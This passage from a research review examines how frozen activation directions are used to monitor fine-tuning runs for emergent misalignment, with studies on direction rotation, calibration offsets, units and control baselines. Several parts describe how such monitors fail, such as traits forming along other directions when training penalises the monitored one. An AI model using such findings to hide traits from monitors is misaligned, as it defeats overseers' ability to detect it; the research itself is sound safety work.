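The shape of the curve can be just as misleading. Suppose a run has 12 intervals between checkpoints, and in each one the activation moves by one unit at right angles to all the earlier movements, so the run has no consistent direction. The endpoint is still $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ units from the start, and each interval contributes $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$ units along the line to it. The curve therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 3.46. The plot looks like steady progress along a meaningful axis, even though the researcher defined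 that axis by the run's endpoint.

Defining the direction as activations on misaligned answers minus activations on aligned answers reduces the problem, because both sets come from the same tuned model and the general shift caused by training mostly cancels. But the researcher still chooses the direction using a model already known to be misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also warns that the two sets of answers may differ in content or style.

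Tracking one run along another run's endpoint removes the circularity. Using a second random seed tests whether the movement is repeatable, and using a different dataset tests whether it is general. A run's own endpoint is still useful for finding when the run covered most of the distance to its final state, but it can't be used to monitor the run during training because it doesn't exist until training is over.

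Nadaf argues that only a direction fixed before fine-tuning can support the claim that fine-tuning recruited something already present in the model. A direction found afterwards may describe the misaligned model well, and removing it may even stop the misbehaviour, but neither result shows that the original model already used it for anything related to misalignment.

The two kinds of direction can also be quite different. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with the original, using a network that learns features for both models together. The main misalignment feature had a cosine of only about 0.17 with a persona vector obtained by the method of Chen and colleagues. That is about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in a space of this dimension, so the two are related. Even so, the projection onto a frozen direction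 can change little across checkpoints while the model shifts a lot along the direction that training took.

### Whether different runs share an endpoint

If fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moved models along the same direction, researchers could use the direction from one tuned model to monitor all the other runs. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that this happens. According to Nadaf, the directions from models trained on different narrow datasets had pairwise cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA configurations cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

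The results are strong, but all the models were LoRA fine-tunes of a single original model. The descriptions of the method also differ. Nadaf describes the direction as a contrast between the misaligned model and its starting point, while Li and colleagues describe it as a mean difference over the misaligned model's own activations.

Nadaf found similar convergence in three published models fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The models scored 0.90 on an index of how much their activation shifts had in common, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But all three datasets have the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer.

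Li and colleagues tested whether the convergence depends on this format. They fully fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several datasets, including insecure code and chats in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as programming tasks while keeping the content. The table gives the cosines between the resulting misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

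| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
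| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The conversational datasets reproduce the high cosines that Soligo and colleagues reported, even with full fine-tuning, but the code datasets don't. So the training method alone can't explain the disagreement. The format of the data appears to matter a great deal, since rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46.

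Noise may account for some of the low values. Models trained on the code versions misbehaved less often, so there were fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction. But noise is a harder explanation to apply to an intervention on the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Before the intervention, 4.48% of its answers were both misaligned and coherent. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

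The intervention result comes from one pair of models, and the comparison doesn't include a random direction, so general disruption could have contributed to the increase. Still, it is good evidence against treating an endpoint from one dataset as a universal misalignment axis. The two sets of findings are compatible if models converge within a data format but not across formats. Researchers who want to monitor a coding run with an endpoint from a medical run should first test whether it works on code.

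In a broader test, Nghiem and colleagues took directions from several runs at once. For each model, they found the seven main directions along which activations had shifted during the calibration runs, which included both insecure code and medical advice. They then used these directions instead of the seven frozen trait directions to predict misalignment on the held-back datasets.

| Directions | Statistical model | Missed dangerous checkpoints | False alarms | AUROC |
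|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Frozen traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Shifts in calibration runs | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% | 0.941 |
| Shifts in calibration runs | Ridge regression | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |

The best monitor overall used the frozen traits with a random forest, a flexible model that combines many decision trees. With ridge regression, a simpler linear model, the directions learned from the calibration runs missed about as many dangerous checkpoints as the frozen traits did and raised far fewer false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues attribute the random forest's poor result on the learned directions to overfitting, since those directions reflect the particular shifts in the calibration data. Which source does better can therefore depend on the statistical model, and testing each source with only one model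 could give the wrong ranking.

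## Whether a direction stays valid as training changes the model

Using a frozen direction across checkpoints helps only if it still measures the trait in the fine-tuned model. Researchers use at least four criteria to call an old direction "valid", and a direction can meet some but not others.

### Four meanings of "valid"

| Meaning | Test at a tuned checkpoint | What a good result leaves open |
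|---|---|---|
| Parallel: the re-extracted direction points nearly the same way | Cosine between the old and new directions | Whether the model uses either of them |
| Separating: cases with the trait still project higher than cases without it | AUROC on labelled cases | Whether all the projections have shifted or stretched |
| Causal: the old direction still changes behaviour | Adding it or removing it while the model writes | Whether the projection tracks behaviour when nobody intervenes |
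| Calibrated: a given projection still means the same amount of the trait | Projections compared with judged behaviour at several checkpoints | Whether the relation holds in other runs |

Suppose harmless answers project at 0 in the original model and malicious ones at 2. After fine-tuning, the same two sets of answers project at 3 and 5. Every malicious answer still scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is still perfect. But harmless answers now project higher than malicious ones used to, and the average has risen by 3. A trajectory plots that average, so it would show a large rise in malice even though the answers are the same.

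In symbols, let $\tau$ be the amount of the trait in an example, and suppose its projection at checkpoint $k$ is $a_k\tau + b_k$, with $a_0 = 1$ and $b_0 = 0$. If $\bar\tau_k$ is the average amount of the trait at checkpoint $k$, the trajectory value is

$$\Delta s_k = \underbrace{(\bar\tau_k - \bar\tau_0)}_{\text{trait changed}} + \underbrace{(a_k - 1)\,\bar\tau_k}_{\text{scale changed}} + \underbrace{b_k}_{\text{offset}}$$

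AUROC depends only on how the cases rank, so adding a constant to every projection or multiplying them all by a positive number does not change it. Most published tests of old directions report AUROC and therefore provide little evidence about the height of a trajectory.

A direction can also keep separating cases after it has stopped affecting behaviour. A model may still represent a request as harmful when that representation no longer affects whether it refuses. For example, the frozen harmfulness classifier from the previous section still separated harmful from harmless requests at the request tokens, even in models whose refusals had weakened.

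### Why separation can survive a rotation

Tsatsos published a direct test of separation in October 2026. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a linear classifier to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied the classifier, without adjusting it, to two later models trained from that base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation (fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model). Tsatsos scored each classifier only on types of request missing from its training data. The table also gives the angle between the difference-in-means directions of the base model and its successor.

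| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC on the base | Old classifier on the successor | Successor's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
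| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old classifier's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Freezing the classifier did lower performance slightly, since a classifier trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in every case. This loss is hard to see in the before-and-after comparison because the classes had also become slightly easier to separate in the successors.

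Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Under distillation, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for length rotated more in every model family. Distillation therefore rotates directions generally in these models, so a cosine of 0.82 to 0.86 isn't evidence that training changed how they represent harm in particular.

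How much the direction rotates depends heavily on the training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained from three or four of the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had safety directions with cosines of at least 0.999 with the originals. A short LoRA run could produce any amount of rotation between these cases.

#### The cosine prediction

A simple calculation predicts a larger loss than Tsatsos found. Separation here is the gap between the two group means divided by the spread within each group. If the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$, the gap along the old direction shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times its original size. If each group forms a round cloud, its spread is the same in every direction, so separation shrinks by the same factor. A 30-degree rotation would therefore leave 87% of the original separation.

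For the four distilled models, this predicts that the old classifier will keep 82% to 86% of the separation that the successor's own classifier achieves. It actually kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%.

This can happen when the clouds aren't round. Suppose the group means are 4 apart, and each cloud has a spread of 2 along the safety direction but only 1 at right angles to it. The separation, which is the gap divided by the spread, is then 2. Now suppose training rotates both clouds by 30 degrees. Along the old direction, the gap falls to 3.46, but the spread also falls, to 1.80, because the old direction now cuts partly across the narrow side of each cloud. The separation is therefore 1.92, or 96% of its original value.

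Tsatsos suggests a related reason. The classifier's weight vector isn't identical to the difference in means, and any part of the rotation at right angles to the weight vector leaves the scores unchanged. The evidence for either explanation is thin because it rests on four averages, and in the chat models the old classifier sometimes kept more than the cosine predicts and sometimes less.

AUROC also falls little when two well-separated groups move closer together. If both groups have bell-shaped scores, cutting a separation of 2 standard deviations by 13% lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89.

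In the example with narrow clouds, separation fell by only 4%, but the raw gap fell by 13%. A trajectory in raw projection units would therefore understate movement along the new direction by 13%. So the scale of a frozen direction may have changed even when it separates cases nearly as well as before.

#### Different models and different labels

Many different directions can separate the same two groups, even when the directions are almost perpendicular. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved classifiers between models from different families. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through each pair and fitted a rotation to line up the two sets of activations, because the models don't share coordinates. On a task with mathematics problems, the rotated direction had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the receiving model's own direction, yet it kept about 95% of the AUROC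 above chance. The test set had only 108 problems.

The sycophancy results are less encouraging. An example was labeled positive if the receiving model changed its answer to match the user's view. AUROC fell from 0.78 with the receiving model's own difference-in-means direction to 0.71 with a transferred one. Some of the drop came from the labels, because the models gave in to users on different prompts.

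The same difficulty applies to trait trajectories. Tsatsos tested a property of the input, which is the easier case because a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful at every checkpoint. Whether a model flatters the user depends on the checkpoint, so a test for a trait needs new labels from the tuned model's own behaviour.

We also can't assume that separation survives every training run. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that classifiers fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still there, because an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) between the old and new activations, fitted on the same inputs without labels, restored the classifiers in all nine cases. A pure rotation accounted for only about half of the drift, so training had also stretched or skewed the space, and a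 cosine wouldn't fully describe the change.

### When the groups stay apart but the level moves

Tsatsos's results include a clear calibration failure. When applied to the base models, the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of the requests in the second prompt set that merely sounded harmful. With the same threshold and prompts, they flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. AUROC on this prompt set changed by no more than 0.042, so checking only AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

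*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measured a drift in the opposite direction. A frozen classifier's average score fell on both harmful and harmless text, but the two stayed separable.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, provide a more detailed case, about beliefs rather than traits. They fine-tuned models on invented documents describing an alternate reality, which is a way to give a model chosen beliefs or habits. Before this fine-tuning, they fitted a truth classifier to the original model's activations on 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the classifier, without refitting it, to statements about whether various things exist, including real ones such as penicillin, fictional ones such as Narnia and names they had made up.

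The same procedure on the same kind of data can weaken a direction much more in one model than in another. After training on the documents, the classifier's AUROC for telling real things from unreal ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama-3.3-70B.

When AUROC falls on fixed labels, either the direction has stopped measuring the property or the property has changed in the model. Testing the direction on unrelated examples helps to distinguish the two. In Qwen, the model's own answers also changed. It began to treat made-up names as real, which a working truth classifier should register. On the kind of statements used to build it, the frozen classifier still had an AUROC of about 0.98 in the tuned Qwen models, so a real change in belief probably explains much of the drop.

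The levels are harder to trust. The table compares the classifier with the model's own probability of answering "real", averaged over four versions of the fine-tuning. The answer probabilities come from a subsample of the names.

| Qwen3-14B | Real things, before | Real things, after | Made-up names, before | Made-up names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 91% | 92% | 6% | 60% |
| Frozen classifier | 76% | 60% | 45% | 50% |

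The model's answers and the classifier's scores both show the gap between real and made-up things shrinking to about a third of its former size. In the answers, the gap shrank because made-up names gained credibility, but in the classifier's scores it shrank mostly because real things lost credibility. Tracking the classifier's scores on real things alone would therefore show belief falling by 16 points, even though the model's answers about them had barely changed.

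If we take the answers as the true level, each point of belief in the answers corresponded to 0.36 points on the classifier before training and 0.32 points after. The scale was fairly stable, but all the readings shifted down by about 12 points. A straight line always fits two groups exactly, so this only illustrates how the error could arise. It is consistent with the worked example's warning that a modest offset can be as large as the effect of interest.

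A direction can also lose validity and regain it later in training. When Nutter and colleagues trained the Qwen models further, on examples that taught them to conceal their new habits, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.91, higher than in the original model. Checking only before and after all the training would have missed the drop to 0.65.

The running example is the best evidence that levels can be usable. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor on some fine-tuning runs, and it made few errors on runs with other datasets. This would be unlikely if the relation between frozen projections and behaviour varied a lot from run to run. But a monitor can learn to correct for an offset that recurs in every run, so one unit of projection may still correspond to different amounts of a trait at different steps. The monitor also combines seven directions, so its accuracy doesn't show that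 any single direction is valid.

### Whether the old direction still changes behaviour

In a May 2026 study of pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B with the early directions described in the previous section, even though their cosine with the final directions was only about 0.3. They added the early directions to the activations of later checkpoints while those answered 20 neutral questions, ten times each. The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, but the timing differed between traits, and humour barely emerged by the end. Directions from pretraining also steered the checkpoints produced by each stage of post-training. The main findings held qualitatively in a second model, Apertus-8B.

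Pretraining changes a model far more than a typical fine-tuning run, so this is encouraging. However, it is a test of steering, and a direction can pass it while being a poor measuring axis. At a cosine of 0.3, an early direction $d_{\text{early}}$ of length one consists of 0.3 units along the final direction $d_{\text{final}}$ and about 0.95 units along some direction $u$ at right angles to it. Its reading of an activation $h$ is

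$$h \cdot d_{\text{early}} = 0.3\,(h \cdot d_{\text{final}}) + 0.95\,(h \cdot u)$$

If the final direction is the one that tracks the trait, then movement along $u$ changes the reading about three times as much as an equal movement in the trait. In steering, a harder push can make up for the weak trait component, provided that movement along $u$ does little harm. In measurement, scaling the reading doesn't correct the imbalance because it enlarges both parts equally.

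The steering effect also shrank after direct preference optimisation, a post-training stage in which the model learns to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The same directions still produced evil and sycophancy, but less of each. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had scaled the steering vector to each model's activation length, so longer activations can't explain the difference.

Other steering vectors also lose some of their effect between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Vectors from chat or mathematics versions gave the base models 28% to 74% of the improvement they got from their own vectors. These transfers went from a later model to an earlier one, whereas a frozen trait direction has to work on checkpoints later than the model it came from.

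#### A direction that only the tuned model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction whose causal role appeared only after training (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*). They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran the same reasoning texts through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a reasoning model distilled from it, then extracted a direction from each model using tokens shortly before backtracking began.

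The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model already represented something that training later connected to backtracking.

A researcher who ran a steering test only on the original model would have rejected this direction as having no effect. The same test could also wrongly accept a direction, since one that steers the original model may lose its connection to behaviour during training. In either case, the same projection would have different implications for behaviour at the start and end of the run, even without any rotation.

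The base model's direction was also a poor classifier. Its projection was positive across much of the reasoning text and didn't cleanly track where backtracking occurred. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model, but their result is enough to show that a direction can pass a steering test without its projection being a useful measure of the behaviour.

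#### Behaviour that returns by another route

A behaviour can also change while activity along its old direction stays nearly the same. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models so that they wrote less, or nothing, along their refusal directions. Average refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. Refusals rose to 61% after full fine-tuning of the edited models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals.

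Training left the edit almost intact. It restored an average of 1% of the original strength with which the weights wrote along the refusal direction, and less than 2% in any model. Across all 20 runs, which included a second behaviour and a second training method, how much of the behaviour returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit was undone.

The projection onto a frozen refusal direction would therefore probably have stayed close to its low starting value while refusals increased tenfold. Glass and colleagues didn't measure projections or steer the models again after fine-tuning to see whether the old direction still had any effect. Their setting is also unusual because the edit blocked the normal route to refusal before training began. An ordinary fine-tuning run leaves that route open and creates less pressure to form another.

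This kind of pressure also arises when the training objective includes the direction. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning, and that the trait formed along other directions instead. Projections onto a frozen direction would then stay flat even though the model had the trait. Sycophancy may likewise have moved to other directions in the Stanford run that rewarded a lower sycophancy projection, so the run's large negative shift isn't good evidence on its own that the model became less sycophantic.

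#### Removing a persona direction during training

Nadaf's July 2026 study tested whether directions that exist before fine-tuning contribute to emergent misalignment. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice while removing, at every forward pass, the activations' components along a small set of the reckless-versus-careful directions described earlier.

When the persona directions were not removed, 27.7% of the answers were misaligned. Removing them throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only while a normally fine-tuned model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%.

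The original directions therefore still mattered in the tuned model, but removing them there eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Training may have created other ways for the model to produce misaligned answers, or removing the directions at the answering stage may be a weaker intervention. If training did create other ways, projections onto the original directions across checkpoints would capture only part of the trait's expression.

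The result during training is less specific than it looks. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, and its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the persona directions may have prevented it from representing a bad adviser at all. The random directions matched the persona directions in number, but not in how much of the activation lay along them, so removing them may have disturbed the model less. The experiment covers only one model, and it tests the directions' causal role without checking whether the level of the projection keeps its meaning.

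### Checks for a frozen direction in a given run

Nutter and colleagues found a difference between Qwen and Llama, so evidence from other models can't settle whether a direction is valid in a new run. A researcher can test the direction itself at a few checkpoints. The last checkpoint is an obvious choice, and an early one is worth including because Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction drifted most sharply after the first pass over the data.

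**Fixed labelled texts.** The check that takes the least work is to run the same set of texts, some with the trait and some without, through each chosen checkpoint. The AUROC shows whether the direction still separates the two groups, but the report should also include each group's mean. If both means rise by the same amount, there is an offset. If the gap between them changes, so has the scale.

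An offset found this way may reflect a real change in the model's disposition, so it isn't necessarily an error to subtract. If fine-tuning has made a model malicious in every context, its activations may shift along the malice direction on all text, including harmless text. Nghiem and colleagues base their whole monitor on such shifts. We can't distinguish a new disposition from unrelated movement from activations alone, so the next check has to involve behaviour.

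**Projections against judged behaviour.** The researcher samples answers at each chosen checkpoint, has a judge score them for the trait and compares the scores with the projections. Suppose that in the original model, answers with a sycophancy score of 20 out of 100 project at 1.0 on average, and answers with a score of 60 project at 3.0. At a later checkpoint, the same scores correspond to 1.8 and 3.8. Each extra point of sycophancy still corresponds to a 0.05 increase in projection, but answers with the same score now project 0.8 higher. If the mean projection rose from 1.0 to 2.8 over the run while the average judged score rose from 20 to 40, 1.0 of the 1.8-unit increase matches the rise in judged sycophancy and the other 0.8 is this offset.

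The offset could still reflect a disposition that rarely shows in the answers, so reporting it separately is safer than subtracting it. This check also needs answers with a range of scores at every checkpoint, but an original model that is hardly ever sycophantic may not produce them without special prompts.

**Steering and removal.** Researchers should add the old direction to the tuned model's activations and, in a separate test, remove it, using a random direction of matched size as a control. Running the same tests on the original model shows whether the effect has grown or weakened. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a removal test at each checkpoint, but they used the checkpoint's own direction, and justifying a frozen direction requires testing the old one.

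**Cosine with a re-extracted direction.** This check is useful mainly as a warning, because separation can persist after a large rotation and behaviour can change without one. The coordinates need rescaling first because a few of them in the residual stream have very large values that can dominate the cosine. In one of Tsatsos's models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used to extract the directions. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave stable values of about 0.82.

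The checks that a direction passes determine how the researcher can use it. If it only separates texts that show the trait from texts that don't, it can rank texts within a checkpoint, but its projections can't be compared between checkpoints. If it also passes the steering and removal tests, there is reason to think that movement along it matters for behaviour. The researcher can read the height of the curve as an amount of the trait only if projections have a stable relation with judged behaviour across the checkpoints being compared.

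## Units, baselines and controls for general drift

A rise of 2 in a projection is hard to interpret without knowing the unit and how much the projection would have risen after harmless training.

### Four units for one movement

Suppose the original model's mean activation has length 100 and a projection of 20 on the trait direction, and its projections have a standard deviation of 8 across the measurement prompts. At a later checkpoint, the projection is 24, but the mean activation has grown to length 150. Researchers could report this change in four ways, where $\sigma_0$ is the original model's standard deviation:

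| Unit | Formula | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | $(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d$ | +4 |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{\bar h_k\cdot d}{\lVert\bar h_k\rVert} - \dfrac{\bar h_0\cdot d}{\lVert\bar h_0\rVert}$ | −0.04 (from 0.20 to 0.16) |
| Share of original length | $\dfrac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d}{\lVert\bar h_0\rVert}$ | +0.04 |
| Standard deviations | $\dfrac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d}{\sigma_0}$ | +0.5 |

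The cosine falls because nearly all of the activation's growth is at right angles to the trait direction. The trait component also grows, but it makes up a smaller part of the whole activation.

Both descriptions are correct. One argument for the cosine is that each layer of a pre-norm transformer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a component's relative size may matter more to later layers than its absolute size. However, a positive cosine falls whenever the activation grows only in directions orthogonal to the trait direction. A raw projection is unaffected by that growth, but it can rise just because the whole activation gets longer. If the activation in the example became 50% longer without changing direction, the raw projection would rise from 20 to 30 while the cosine stayed at 0.20.

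Dividing by the original length or the original standard deviation rescales the curve by a constant and keeps its shape. The cosine can change the shape because it divides by each checkpoint's own activation length. Plotting that length beside the trajectory shows whether this effect matters in a given run.

Changes in activation length don't always matter. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, and compared their final-layer activations with the original model's scoring direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, typical activation lengths stayed between 145 and 147 through every kind of fine-tuning, but the mean cosine for sound answers fell from 0.209 to almost zero, so a change in length can't explain the fall.

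Raw projections can't be compared directly between models with very different activation lengths. Lengths varied roughly 80-fold across the models Nghiem and colleagues studied, so a shift of 1 in one model could be as large, relative to its activations, as a shift of 80 in another. Both they and Kaplan divided projections by the original model's activation length, and Kaplan reported readings in thousandths of that length.

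Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their steering by each checkpoint's own activation length. But dividing a trajectory's projections by that length would give the cosine again, which changes when activations grow in directions unrelated to the trait.

Expressing a shift in **standard deviations** shows how large it is compared with ordinary differences between prompts. The result depends on the prompt set, because adding more varied prompts can raise $\sigma_0$ and make the same shift look smaller. The size in standard deviations also doesn't by itself determine statistical significance, since a shift of 0.1 can be detectable with thousands of prompts but not with 20.

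The standard deviation should come from the original model, because fine-tuning can change the spread too. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the activations for harmful answers became nearly parallel after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Assuming they all had about the same length, their spread around the mean fell from about 17% of that length to about 3%. Dividing by the tuned model's spread could therefore make an unchanged raw shift look five times as large.

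### Fine-tuning moves activations anyway

Training on any dataset can change how a model represents topics, formats and instructions, and some of that change will usually lie along a trait direction.

Harmless data can also change behaviour outside its subject. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fully fine-tuned three chat models on mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B's score on a truthfulness benchmark fell from 61.0 to 50.6, and its safety score fell from 65.9 to 60.0. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six benchmarks outside mathematics rose slightly. A shift in projection after benign training may therefore be incidental or reflect a real side effect.

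Nghiem and colleagues looked for a common pattern in the final trait readings of their 48 calibration runs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along it mainly meant lower harmlessness and helpfulness readings and a higher power-seeking reading.

Benign runs also moved along this axis, so "misalignment axis" would be a misleading name for it. In LLaMA and Gemma, training on school mathematics shifted the seven readings in nearly the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, and only the size of the shift distinguished the two. In Mistral and Qwen, the benign shifts were smaller and also pointed somewhat away from the axis.

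The reward models show an even larger general effect. In the original Llama model, the mean cosine with the scoring direction was 0.258 higher for sound answers than for harmful ones. This gap shrank by 92%, to 0.021, in the control run and reversed slightly in the runs on harmful medical and financial advice, to −0.018 and −0.025. Without the control run, a reader would probably attribute the whole collapse to the harmful content.

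### Random directions

The simplest control asks how far the activation moved along a direction chosen at random. If the mean activation moves a distance $D$ in a space of $n$ dimensions, its projection onto a random unit vector will typically change by about

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt n}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length $D$ typically changes the projection onto a random direction by about $D/64$. For a shift of length 3, that is about 0.05, so a change of 0.3 in the trait projection would be about six times the typical change along a random direction.

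Random directions are a weak control. Real activations and training updates are concentrated in a small part of the space, so two directions that both come from real text tend to overlap far more than random ones do. In weight space, Nadaf compared the first training update on several datasets with the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary benign chat, but only 0.0000029 for a random direction. The value for benign chat was higher than that for insecure code and about 8,000 times that for the random direction.

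A change above the random level also doesn't show which way the weights moved. In the refusal experiments described earlier, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly fine-tuning altered the weights along each steered direction and compared this with 1,000 random directions. On average, the steered direction changed by 1.21% of its original presence in the weights and the random ones by 0.55%, but the same updates undid only 0.09% of the edit.

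A stronger control is to shuffle the trait labels, which keeps the extraction data but destroys the contrast. In their steering tests, Moskvoretskii and colleagues randomly flipped the "with trait" and "without trait" labels on the answers and recomputed the difference in means. They also tested purely random vectors, using three seeds for each control. Both controls had little effect, while the real directions changed trait expression 3 to 10 times as much.

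The same idea would work well for trajectories, although this experiment tested steering rather than drift. A shuffled direction comes from the same answers as the real one, so it is more likely than a random direction to align with common variation in the activations. Computing it doesn't require generating new answers. A researcher could compute 100 shuffled directions, scale each to length one, and check whether the trait curve leaves the range of the control curves.

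### Directions for unrelated concepts

Another option is to extract directions for concepts that have little to do with the trait. Nghiem and colleagues chose verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity, and extracted them in much the same way as the alignment traits. They also drew ten sets of seven random directions at right angles to each other. With a random forest fitted to each set, the monitors missed these shares of the dangerous checkpoints:

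| Seven directions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Unrelated concepts | 36.9% |
| Random, average of ten draws | 43.9% |

The choice of directions clearly matters for this task. But the random sets detected more than half of the dangerous checkpoints, probably because the harmful runs moved further in general. Detecting some misalignment is therefore weak evidence that a direction measures anything specific.

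The unrelated concepts did only slightly better than random directions, which suggests that a recognisable meaning isn't enough to make a direction predict well. However, the comparison tests whole sets of directions in a prediction task, so it doesn't show that the honesty direction, for instance, tracks honesty better than the warmth direction does.

Unrelated concepts aren't perfectly neutral controls either. Nadaf found an overlap of 0.182 between the subspaces for persona and writing style, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0016 for random subspaces. A real change in persona could therefore shift the projection onto a style direction. If formality and malice both shift, the formality shift doesn't prove that the malice shift is incidental. Comparing the sizes of the two shifts across harmful and benign runs is more informative.

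### Total displacement

The length of the whole activation shift, $\lVert\bar h_k - \bar h_0\rVert$, measures how much the model moved without reference to any trait. Dividing the change in projection by this length gives the cosine between the shift and the trait direction:

$$\frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d}{\lVert\bar h_k - \bar h_0\rVert}$$

If this value stays constant while the trajectory rises, the model is moving further in the same mixture of directions. If the value rises, the trait makes up a growing share of the movement.

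Displacement is a good predictor of misalignment by itself. Using only displacement, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.959, compared with 0.939 for the evil direction. A trait direction can therefore rank checkpoints well partly because it responds to the size of the overall shift, so any study that reports a high AUROC should also report the displacement baseline.

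Displacement worked well here partly because the harmless runs in the test set moved little. It should work less well when harmless training also causes large shifts, as it can over long runs.

### Matched benign training

The most convincing control is a second training run with the same prompts, number of examples and settings, but harmless answers. Nghiem and colleagues built one from a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt, then trained each model separately on 1,000 reckless answers and on the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds. The table shows the final checkpoints. The shift is the length of the vector of changes in the seven traits, and the shares for Mistral and Gemma are estimates from the reported confidence intervals.

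| Model | Misaligned after reckless answers | Misaligned after safe answers | Benign shift as share of dangerous shift | Predicted misalignment, reckless / safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 72% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 65% | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | about 36% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
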